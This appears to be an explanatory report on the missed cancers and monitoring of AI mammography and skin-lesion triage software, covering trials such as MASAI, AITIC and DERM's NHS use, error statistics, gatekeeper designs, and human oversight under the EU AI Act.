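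Two of the seven cancers scored 3, two scored 4 and three scored 5. In a programme that cleared every score up to 5, the three that scored 5 would be near misses. In MASAI, where only a score of 10 led to a second reading, all seven would have been far below the threshold, so even those three would have been confident errors.

Three of the seven were tubular cancers, a slow-growing type with an excellent outlook, and measured 7 mm or less. Finding one of these one screening round later might do little harm. Three others were 20 mm across, and one of those was grade 3, the most aggressive grade. One of the 20 mm tumours did not show on the mammogram, and the radiologists had recalled that woman because of an enlarged lymph node.

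A panel of three radiologists judged the other six cancers clearly visible. All six appeared as spiculated masses (dense spots with spikes radiating from them), one of the best-known signs of breast cancer. The published example is a 7 mm spiculated tubular cancer that the AI scored 3. Six of the seven women had dense breasts, but the radiologists had still found these cancers.

The software did much better with cancers that appeared mainly as calcifications, all of which scored 6 or more. The researchers could not work out why it had missed the visible masses. Their panel knew the diagnosis and had the pathology reports, so the cancers may have looked more obvious to the panel than to a radiologist in a routine session.

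### What larger reviews found

Lunit's software missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%) in a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI mammography misses*. The missed cancers were more common in younger women and tended to be 2 cm or smaller and of lower grade. Three radiologists reviewed them and judged 95 (61.7%) to be actionable. They attributed these misses to dense tissue (56 cases), a position outside the main area of breast tissue (22), distorted tissue (12) and faint calcifications (5).

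According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools*, the researchers counted a cancer as missed if the software failed to mark the right place. Some of the 154 missed cancers may therefore have scored high because of a mark elsewhere. In RSNA's *AI False Negatives in Breast Cancer*, Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, encourages radiologists to use AI to read faster but to stay vigilant about the areas where it tends to miss cancers.

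van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, tested the same company's software and reached a less worrying result. They picked out 15 cancers that the software had scored below 10 out of 100 although at least one radiologist had flagged them, and 11 that at least one radiologist had missed and the software had flagged. Fourteen other radiologists then examined all 26. They called the software's missed cancers "very visible" in only 17% of their ratings, compared with 26% for the cancers that people had missed. The software's misses were also smaller, with a median of 9 mm against 21 mm.

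These radiologists did not have the pathology reports, which probably explains part of the difference from Malmö. They also agreed poorly with one another, so whether a cancer counts as "visible" depends partly on the radiologist. Many of the cancers that software misses are also hard for people to detect, but a minority are not.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The table shows the scores for the cancers that radiologists found at screening and for the interval cancers.

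| Score | Found at screening, version 1.7 | Found at screening, version 2.1 | Interval cancers, version 1.7 | Interval cancers, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 22 |
| 4 to 7 | 27 | 9 | 42 | 45 |
| 8 to 9 | 63 | 38 | 49 | 44 |
| 10 | 642 | 689 | 90 | 89 |

Version 1.7 gave all five cancers in its top row the lowest possible score, 1. Radiologists had recalled these women, and doctors had confirmed cancer. The newer version gave none of the 737 cancers found at screening a score of 1 and only one a score of 2, so updates can remove many of these errors.

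The update also lowered the scores of eleven cancers from 10 to 9 or less. Both radiologists had rated three of these as at least moderately suspicious. Ten of the eleven were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that some cancers can score lower even when the average score rises.

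The share of cancers that AI scores as low risk can differ between sites even when they use the same software version. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations. Two of the studies used Transpara 1.6.0 and counted scores of 7 or less as low. Nine of the 114 cancers found at screening in the German study had low scores, compared with none of 98 in the Spanish study. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Most of the seven studies counted the missed cancers without describing them, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

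### How an unfamiliar cancer gets a low score

The score measures how much evidence of cancer the software has found, so a low score does not mean that cancer has been ruled out. The version of Transpara used in the Malmö study first looks for regions that resemble masses or calcifications, then rates how suspicious each one is, and finally combines the ratings into one score, which stays low if the software finds no suspicious region.

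A simplified calculation shows why doubt may be missing. Many networks add up the evidence for cancer into a single number, z, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z is −6 for an image with no suspicious features, and a typical tumour adds 8. A healthy breast then scores 0.2% and a typical tumour 88%. A tumour that only partly resembles those in the training images might add 4 and score 12%, which a careful reader would treat as doubtful. A tumour with none of the features the network has learned adds nothing, so it scores 0.2%, the same as a healthy breast.

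This problem is most likely to affect rare types of cancer. The company had trained the version used in Malmö on about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms. If an unusual type of tumour made up one in 1,000 of the abnormal ones, the software would have had about nine examples to learn from. A radiologist may never have seen that type either, but can still notice that something looks odd and ask a colleague.

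The clearly visible cancers in Malmö looked typical, so unfamiliarity does not explain every low score. An unfamiliar image can also raise the score instead of lowering it. This happened in Scotland and later in London, where newer machines made Google's software flag too many women.

### A machine upgrade in Aberdeen

Before GEMINI, the Aberdeen team tested Kheiron's Mia software on 55,916 past screens from NHS Grampian, taken between 2016 and 2019. At the company's preset threshold, the software flagged 47.7% of the women. The company then calculated a threshold for the centre, but there were still jumps in the flag rate partway through the data. The researchers traced each jump to the date of a software upgrade on one of the mammography machines.

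| | Before the machine's upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women flagged by Mia each month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Share flagged by the first human reader each month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| Threshold that Mia needed to keep its flag rate stable | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Mia had not changed, and the human readers performed much as before. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the jump followed each upgrade, so another cause is unlikely. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. The first reader flagged 86.1% of those cancers.

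In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists uses this case to warn hospitals about upgrades. The warning is sound, but the College misdescribes the case. The researchers were analysing stored mammograms, so Mia's flags led to no recalls, although the College presents the case as something that happened in a working service. The flag rate of nearly 50% came from the preset threshold, not from the upgrade, as the College claims.

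The same kind of mismatch could also make the software flag too few women. If a centre set Mia's threshold at 0.43 on upgraded machines and then used that threshold on a machine with the older software, Mia would clear women with scores between 0.27 and 0.43 whom it was meant to flag.

A software fault can affect far more women than one reader's lapse. A reader in England who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 43 women with cancers that screening will find. If that reader starts to overlook one type of tumour, the harm is limited to those women, and in double reading a colleague may catch the mistake. A software fault can affect every site where the same conditions arise at once, and it continues until somebody notices.

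Software faults have one advantage over the mistakes of a tired radiologist, which nobody can reproduce. If a supplier discovers why its product missed some cancers, it can correct the fault everywhere and run the new version on stored mammograms to find other women who may be affected.

### How many such errors a trial could miss

An error that never occurs in a trial can still happen. If its true rate is p per woman, the chance of seeing no case among n women is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/n for large n.

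If no cases occurred among 53,000 women, about the size of one group in MASAI, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/53,000, or 5.7 per 100,000. Britain carries out about 2.1 million breast screens a year, so a rate that high would mean about 119 cases a year. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of women. These rates and case counts are hypothetical, not results from any trial.

| Women observed with no case | Upper bound per 100,000 | Cases a year that the bound allows in 2.1 million screens |
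|---|---|---|
| 9,581 (the Malmö study) | 31 | 658 |
| 53,000 (one group in MASAI) | 5.7 | 119 |
| 220,000 (one arm of EDITH) | 1.4 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 6 |

In the Swedish study, in Malmö, the AI gave no cancer a score of 1 or 2, and the researchers noted that clearing mammograms with those scores unread would have missed none. In Norway, a later version of the software gave a score of 1 to five cancers among 117,709 examinations, or 4 per 100,000. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 such cancers in a group the size of Malmö's, so finding none there was not surprising. We would expect about 90 in 2.1 million screens.

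An extra 119 missed cancers would also be hard to notice in national statistics. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, Britain would have about 6,300 a year. An increase of 119 is under 2%, and chance alone can change the annual total by more than that.

The calculation also assumes that future women and mammography machines resemble those in the trial. MASAI used one type of machine, so even if the AI had missed no cancers in the trial, that result could not be used to set an upper limit on how many it might miss after an upgrade to a different type.

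### Are average results enough?

One reply is that two human readers also miss cancers, and that patients are better off with whichever method finds more of them. A missed cancer does a woman the same harm whether a person or software missed it. If software prevents several misses for each one it causes, rejecting it because its mistakes look strange would leave more women with undetected cancer.

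Good evidence supports this view. In the Aberdeen data, Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, including all three that reviewers had so far classed as clearly visible on the earlier mammogram. RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* describes software that located nearly a third of the interval cancers on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* covers a study in which AI found nearly a quarter of interval cancers, all of them missed by two human readers. In the AIMS simulation, reading with AI missed 40 cancers but found a larger number of additional ones.

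Letting AI clear many women without a human reading might reduce cancer detection only slightly on average. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated a Norwegian service in which nobody read examinations that AI scored 1 to 5. The share of women with a detected cancer fell from 0.61% to 0.60%. It could have risen to 0.63% if radiologists had caught the interval cancers that the simulation sent to a consensus meeting.

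The reply is convincing for isolated misses, as long as the programme considers the harm from each missed cancer and not just the number of cancers found. Finding a 7 mm tubular cancer doesn't make up for missing a 20 mm grade 3 cancer. The misses could also occur mainly in one group, such as women with dense breasts. Dense tissue was the most common reason for the actionable misses in the Lunit study, although in MASAI, where a person read every mammogram, sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was higher with AI.

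The reply is weaker for failures that affect all readings at once, because a trial may not measure the true average number of missed cancers. Suppose each of 400 readers has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that makes them miss 5 cancers. About four of them will, so the programme will miss about 20 cancers a year, or 40 in a bad year. Now suppose all the readings depend on one product, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes it miss 2,000 cancers. The average is again 20 missed cancers a year.

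In advance, each woman's risk is the same in both programmes. But there is a 98% chance that no fault will occur during a two-year trial of the product, so its researchers would probably report no loss from using the software. The trial of the human readers would give a nearly correct estimate of the risk. If average outcomes are what matter, a programme has to account for failures too rare to have occurred in its trial, and the only way to limit the harm from them is to detect them quickly.

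### Random samples and interval cancers

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the screens the software clears, but this is an inefficient way to find isolated errors. If 2.1 million screens included 119 such errors, a random tenth would be 210,000 mammograms with about 12 errors. Readers would probably miss some of those, because people search less well when cancer is so rare.

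It would help to choose mammograms for checking by their AI score. In Norway, version 1.7 of the AI system gave a score of 1 to 12.2% of examinations, and radiologists had found cancer in about one in 2,900 of these. Nationally, reading a tenth of such mammograms would take about 26,000 readings and include about nine cancers. To keep the check independent, the programme would have to hide the scores from the readers and mix the sample into ordinary batches.

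Samples are much better at finding a large shared fault. If an upgrade made the software clear a fifth of the cancers it used to flag, every 1,000 cleared mammograms would include about 1.5 extra cancers. A sample of 4,000 would contain about six of these extra cancers, enough to raise the alarm within weeks at a large centre.

Where a person still reads every image, the programme can also compare that person's decisions with the software's. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking how often the two disagree, and gives the example of software for detecting collapsed lungs, where the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. This comparison costs little, but it cannot reveal cancers that both miss, and it is less reliable when readers see the software's score before deciding.

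Auditing interval cancers finds the cancers that everyone missed. Reviewers look up the score of the earlier mammogram and check whether the tumour was visible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* did this for 46 interval cancers. The software had given 19 of them scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found nothing suspicious in 12 of those 19 in hindsight. A programme would need to study the other seven.

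Audits of interval cancers are slow to reveal faults because women in England wait three years between screens. Services may also lack the time to review the cancers. In the Aberdeen study, reviewers had not yet classified 70 of 156 interval cancers because of disruption from COVID-19. By the time an audit exposes a fault, the supplier may have replaced the software, and many more women may have had the same wrong result.

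Checks before an update are faster. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes running each new version on fixed sets of test cases, as a practical alternative to a new clinical trial. These tests should catch a serious decline. But only 1.5% of the Norwegian cancers lost their top score after the update, so a set with 100 cancers would include one or two of them on average. Fixed test images also come from existing machines, so they can't show how a machine upgrade would affect the AI's scores.

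A hospital can cover that gap by running the software silently on its own new mammograms. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test in South Birmingham. Mia ran alongside ordinary double reading for eight months, and staff reviewed the cases in which it disagreed with the human readers. Of the women recalled, 78 had cancer. If Mia missed the same share as in Aberdeen, staff would have had about seven missed cancers to examine, enough to spot a major problem but not a rare one.

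### A second algorithm, or a human for doubtful cases

A second AI product from another company could read every mammogram that the first one clears, for far less than the cost of a radiologist's time. As with two human readers, the second product would add less the more often both miss the same cancers.

Two AI products would probably give low scores to many of the same cancers. ScreenPoint's and Lunit's products both seem strong on calcifications and weaker on small masses in dense breasts. Companies also train their software largely on cancers that radiologists have found, so the same rare types may be missing from all their training data. And both products would analyse the same image. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested how seven properties of the examination, such as X-ray exposure and compression force, affected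 11 AI models and a combination of them. These properties affected radiologists as well as AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

Researchers can easily investigate this by running several products on the same stored cancer scans and counting the cancers that every product scores low. The EDITH researchers plan to run the trial's four products on its mammograms, which would supply the data. A second product would still add false alarms that somebody would have to review.

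In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) propose another system, which decides the clear cases itself and refers uncertain ones to a radiologist. Four of the six authors worked for Vara, and the PRAIM study later tested Vara's software.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a stricter version, in which two radiologists read every uncertain case. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the researchers used 41,469 past examinations, which included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the estimated probability of cancer is 50% and falls towards zero as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%.

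Healthcare in Europe reports that only one of the 332 cancers would have been missed because the software classified the woman as healthy with high confidence. She was 52, and radiologists had recalled her after arbitration. The result is encouraging, but one case in 41,469 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per 100,000.

Entropy doesn't solve the problem of the unfamiliar tumour either, because it is calculated from the same cancer risk estimate. In the earlier example, the partly familiar tumour with a score of 12% has an entropy of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radiologist might see it. The unfamiliar one, with a score of 0.2%, has an entropy of about 0.02 and would be treated as certain. A separate test of whether an image resembles the training data might detect images from a new machine, but an ordinary-looking mammogram with one unrecognised tumour could still pass.

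Referral therefore works best on errors that already look doubtful, and programmes have to find the rest through sampling and audits. Verboom expects that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their mammograms, if programmes combine a measure of uncertainty with quality control. She said in an RSNA press release that "we're not there yet."

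## Screening decisions in cancer with no human reader

In MASAI, in Stockholm and in EDITH, at least one person reads every mammogram. The next step is to let software clear some people without a human reader, as AutoPap did with cervical smears and IDx-DR does with retinal photographs. Spanish researchers have tested this on mammograms, and some NHS hospitals already do it for patients with suspected skin cancer.

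### Mammograms that only software sees

In a gatekeeper design, a form of triage, women whose AI scores fall below a cut-off automatically get a normal result, and radiologists read the other women's images, usually in pairs. If a woman with cancer scores below the cut-off, no reader or arbitration panel can catch the mistake.

An early test, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used 2,652 mammograms from older reading experiments. Clearing every mammogram that the AI scored 5 or lower out of 10 would have cut the reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Later results are better. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated several cut-offs on 99,489 Norwegian examinations, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. Each row of the table includes the examinations in the row above, and the last column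 is calculated from the published counts.

| Examinations cleared unread | Share of all examinations | Cancers lost | Further examinations cleared for each further cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 | 3,677 |
| Scores 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 | 2,550 |
| Scores 1 to 7, or 1 to 9 in denser breasts | 77.0% | 33 | 514 |

The last step raises the overall share of cancers missed from 3.1% to 4.8%, adding one missed cancer for every 514 examinations that radiologists no longer have to read. Two radiologists would need about 1,030 readings to find that cancer, fewer than the 1,280 readings a second reader in England needs to find one extra cancer. A programme that still pays for second readings should therefore not clear these examinations without a human reader.

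*An artificial intelligence based mammography screening protocol*, the simulation that preceded the Danish programme's use of AI, cleared mammograms scoring below 5 without a human reading them and automatically recalled women with the highest scores. Hospital Healthcare reports that this reduced the radiologists' workload by 62.6% and lowered sensitivity by about one percentage point.

### Using the saved time for a better test

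A gatekeeper can also free radiologists' time for a slower but more sensitive test. Tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography, helps reveal tumours hidden by overlapping tissue but takes longer to read. In *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022) applied Transpara 1.7 to examinations of 14,772 women in Malmö who had had both forms of mammography. Their gatekeeper cleared the 49.5% of examinations that scored 3 or lower.

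| Reading method | Human readings | Cancers found | False-positive recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, two radiologists | 29,544 | 95 | 272 |
| Tomosynthesis, two radiologists | 29,544 | 127 | 404 |
| Tomosynthesis, gatekeeper then two radiologists | 14,920 | 121 | 293 |
| Tomosynthesis, one radiologist | 14,772 | 115 | 315 |
| Tomosynthesis, software alone | 0 | 99 | 229 |

If tomosynthesis takes twice as long to read as mammography, radiologists using the gatekeeper would find 26 more cancers with tomosynthesis than with mammography in the same reading time. Using the gatekeeper and reading half of the examinations twice took almost the same number of readings as having one radiologist read them all, but found six more cancers and caused fewer false alarms.

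The result for the software alone is less certain. There was no record of a consensus discussion for women whom the software flagged but both radiologists had cleared, so Dahlblom and colleagues assumed that panels would recall the women with the top 2% of scores.

The gatekeeper cleared seven cancers that screening had found, including a 10 mm tubular cancer that scored 2. A stricter cut-off would still have missed cancers, because three of the 3,727 examinations with scores of 1 or less showed cancers that radiologists had found. Dahlblom and colleagues suggest that the software does not yet use all the information in tomosynthesis, partly because companies have fewer such images for training. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes more recent and encouraging Norwegian results, from a simulation on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations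 that cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

### AITIC: a prospective test in Córdoba

The Spanish AITIC study tested using AI to decide which breast screening examinations radiologists needed to read. It covered new examinations from 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 between March 2022 and January 2024. About 55% had mammography and the rest had tomosynthesis. The software, Transpara 1.7, cleared examinations that it scored from 1 to 7 without a human reader. Two radiologists read the others with the software's marks and scores. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account of the results.

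| Result | Two radiologists without AI | Gatekeeper, then two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The software cleared 19,917 women, but no woman's care depended on that result alone. According to the registry entry copied by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the study had a single group, and radiologists also double read every case without the software. If the software cleared a woman but those radiologists did not, she could still be recalled and treated. AITIC therefore measured what automatic clearance would have missed without exposing women to those misses.

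The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. Recalls rose by 14.8% in relative terms, exceeding the 5% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set. OncoDaily reports that recall failed the non-inferiority test, although Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly writes that it was non-inferior.

The extra detections came from the examinations that people read with AI support, since an automatic clearance can't find a cancer. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary reading missed, and missed 24 that ordinary reading found. The software had cleared 11 of those 24, and radiologists using the software had failed to recall the other 13. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed using its software to 54 missed without it. The fair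 comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours AI but is little help in judging whether it is safe to clear women without a person reading their mammograms.

The value of having one radiologist read the low-scoring examinations depends mainly on the 11 cancers among them. ScreenPoint reports that only one of the two ordinary readers had flagged the woman in 91% of these cases, which must mean 10 of the 11. A single radiologist would therefore have found about six of the cancers, or one for every 3,300 readings or so, a much lower yield than the second reader's in England. At the average Norwegian reading time of 41 seconds, finding each one would take a radiologist about 38 hours. Some programmes may think that worthwhile, while others may prefer to spend the time on more sensitive tests or shorter waits.

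Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The published percentages imply that the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared, compared with one per 5,400 mammograms. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few cases, but it is consistent with the concern about tomosynthesis in Malmö. The AI strategy left detection and recall roughly unchanged in tomosynthesis, and nearly all of the overall increase in detection came from mammography.

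The cut-off may not transfer between hospitals either. In Córdoba, 65.5% of tomosynthesis examinations scored 7 or lower. In Malmö, where the machines and the number of views differed, the same version of Transpara scored 85% of examinations 7 or lower, including 23 of the 135 cancers found at screening. A hospital that copied Córdoba's cut-off could clear far more cancers than it expected.

Like ScreenTrustCAD, AITIC could not compare interval cancers, because every woman had both kinds of reading. It also could not show whether the extra detections included overdiagnosis, which is a real possibility because the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10.1% more invasive ones.

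### DERM and the dermatologist's second look

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. It is used for patients whom a doctor has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer, not for population screening. Cancer is therefore more common among these patients than among women who attend breast screening.

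NHS hospitals using DERM generally began with a second read by a dermatologist, who checked the photographs of lesions that DERM had classified as benign. Some sites have since dropped this check, so patients whom DERM clears can go home without a dermatologist assessing them. Specialists still assess the patients it flags.

Medical Device Network's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* covers a 2024 evaluation in which DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma, meaning that 99.8% of the lesions it called free of melanoma were. The figure for dermatologists examining patients in person was 98.9%. At first sight, DERM misses two melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions and dermatologists miss 11.

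But negative predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Write p for the share of lesions that are melanomas. Then:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* compares DERM's negative predictive value in NHS use with a figure for dermatologists from a meta-analysis of other studies. DERM's is higher, but some or all of the gap could reflect different patients, so it doesn't establish that DERM is more accurate. Negative predictive value depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions tested. A test with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a negative predictive value of 99.9% if 2% of lesions are melanomas and 98.9% if 13% are.

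Skin Analytics argues for dropping the second read on grounds of cost and capacity. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. NICE's *The technologies* gives the company's charge for a dermatologist's review as £17 a case, so £60,000 would pay for roughly 3,500 reviews. If DERM is right to clear 99.8% of those cases, about seven would be melanomas. A dermatologist looking at the same photographs would probably catch some of them, but not all.

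These seven missed melanomas are an estimate, not a count from autonomous sites. A hospital that stops checking cleared lesions loses the quickest way to count its misses, as Stockholm did when it removed the second radiologist. The hospital then has to find out whether discharged patients later developed melanoma, which can take years.

### NICE's conditions and DERM's spread in 2026

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before any NHS use of DERM. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allowed the NHS to use DERM while it gathers further evidence. The recommendation lasts three years, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion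 analysis technology*.

Daly, who founded and runs Skin Analytics, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that a dermatologist must still review patients with skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The software may also have been trained on too few examples of rare cancers to recognise them, but this condition does not require a dermatologist to check for them in patients with lighter skin.

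NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. On 6 October, Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) announced a regional rollout that the company calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. A week earlier, the company had publicised an evaluation by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, claiming in the headline that DERM frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity.

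An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, was less favourable. The partnership modelled pathways with and without the second read and found that DERM saved more dermatologist time than ordinary remote assessment of photographs. But when it analysed costs and health effects, it found higher costs and worse health at two sites, including Chelsea and Westminster, and lower costs at two others.

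### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk medical devices, so medical software can be approved to make some decisions alone. Transpara has no such approval for mammograms. In March 2026 ScreenPoint wrote that its European certificate covers Transpara only as an aid to a physician, and that using it to rule out cancer without a human reading the mammogram would be investigational.

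Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment under device law. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

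The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether a person must look at each mammogram. On a strict interpretation, letting software clear women without a radiologist seeing their images would leave no effective oversight, because the radiologist couldn't override a wrong clearance. On a looser interpretation, a programme could comply by checking samples, tracking how many women the software clears and shutting it down if something goes wrong. One point in favour of the looser interpretation is that the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for medical images.

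Hovda and colleagues, the Norwegian researchers who estimated radiologists' working hours, treat replacing one reader as the largest reduction possible under current European rules. They base this on the guidelines for double reading and on their understanding that people must oversee AI decisions in health care. But they point out that the procedures for oversight still need to be defined, and that a future definition might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

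In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers suggest that the looser form of oversight would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance. These measures could catch a poorly positioned breast or a sudden change in the share of women cleared, but they would be unlikely to reveal a single high-confidence error on a good image.

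### The only reader in the United States

Most American mammograms have one human reader, so using AI as a gatekeeper in the United States would leave many women with none. Software used there also has a lower standard to meet, since it is compared with one reader rather than two. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues write in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024) that AI readers compare well with individual radiologists but cannot match screening systems that use several. Dahlblom and colleagues likewise found that Transpara was about as accurate as one radiologist but less accurate than two.

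This gives supporters of autonomous reading a stronger argument in the United States than in Europe. If software is as accurate as the radiologist it replaces, patients are no worse off on average, and radiologists can spend more time on suspicious images. Opponents can reply that a software fault could affect many hospitals at once, with no second reader to catch the errors.

In June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America objected to autonomous AI in a joint letter to the FDA. They thought the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the software's safety and effectiveness without more rigorous testing and surveillance, and that it should not yet be used on patients. Both societies represent radiologists, who have a professional interest in the outcome, but the later jumps in flag rates in Aberdeen and London support their concern that software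 can behave differently at a new site.

No mammography AI appears to have FDA authorisation to read alone as of late 2026, and ScreenPoint stated in March that Transpara did not have it. Federal mammography rules are another obstacle, because they require each written report to name the physician who interpreted the images. These rules did not affect the FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR, because they apply only to mammography.

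PRISM, a randomised trial led by the University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses, is testing AI as an aid to radiologists. It compares their readings with and without AI support across several US states. The trial should show whether AI helps a lone reader find more cancers or recall fewer healthy women, two of the aims that Milch and Lee (2025) set out in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*. Because a radiologist reads every mammogram in both groups, PRISM can't show what would happen without one. It could strengthen the case for keeping the human reader if radiologists and AI together do clearly better than either alone.

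### What patients will accept

Dahlblom and colleagues cite a 2019 Swedish survey in which 59% of women in breast screening said they would trust a reading by a computer alone, and 84% said they would trust a computer combined with a human reader. In another survey they cite, American primary care providers were equally inclined to recommend either type of reading. The Swedish survey predates the large trials, so opinions may have changed since. In skin cancer services, patients and clinicians have shown considerable resistance to decisions made without a dermatologist.

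Because of these attitudes, Dahlblom and colleagues prefer replacing the second reader with AI, even though their AI gatekeeper performed slightly better. They expect people to accept a programme more easily if a person still reads every examination, and think trust in AI will grow as people meet it elsewhere.

Distrust could also lead to deaths if it kept women from attending. In AITIC, the software cleared 11 of the 252 cancers that either method found, or 4.4%. If 5% of women stopped attending because no person might look at their mammograms, and they had the same risk of cancer as the others, the programme would miss about as many cancers as it would through the software's clearances. Women who say they would not trust a computer might still attend, and AITIC can't show how many would stay away because it included only women who had signed a consent form. EDITH's participants have been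 promised that a person will look at every image, so a British programme that later chose a gatekeeper would first have to tell women that this might no longer happen.
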